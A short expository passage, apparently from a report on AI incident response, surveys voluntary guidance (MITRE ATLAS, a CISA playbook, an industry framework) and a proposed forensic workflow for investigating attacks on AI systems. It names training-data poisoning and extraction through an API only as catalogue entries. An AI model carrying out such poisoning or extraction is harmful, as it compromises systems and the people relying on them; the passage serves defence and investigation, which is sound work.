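Existing guidance for responders is voluntary and mostly covers naming attacks and sharing information about them. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has entries for poisoning training data and for extracting information through an API. It gives responders at different companies a common vocabulary, but they can't determine from an entry whether somebody used the technique. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, explains how companies can report AI incidents to the agency and to each other.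 The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry body, has published a framework for responding to incidents in AI systems.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun offer a workflow closer to a forensic procedure. The investigator establishes what access they have, lists the evidence they can reach, collects the most short-lived items first, hashes and documents everything, and states in the report which conclusions the missing evidence rules out. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe the workflow as a first scaffold, and nobody has yet tested it on a collection of real investigations.
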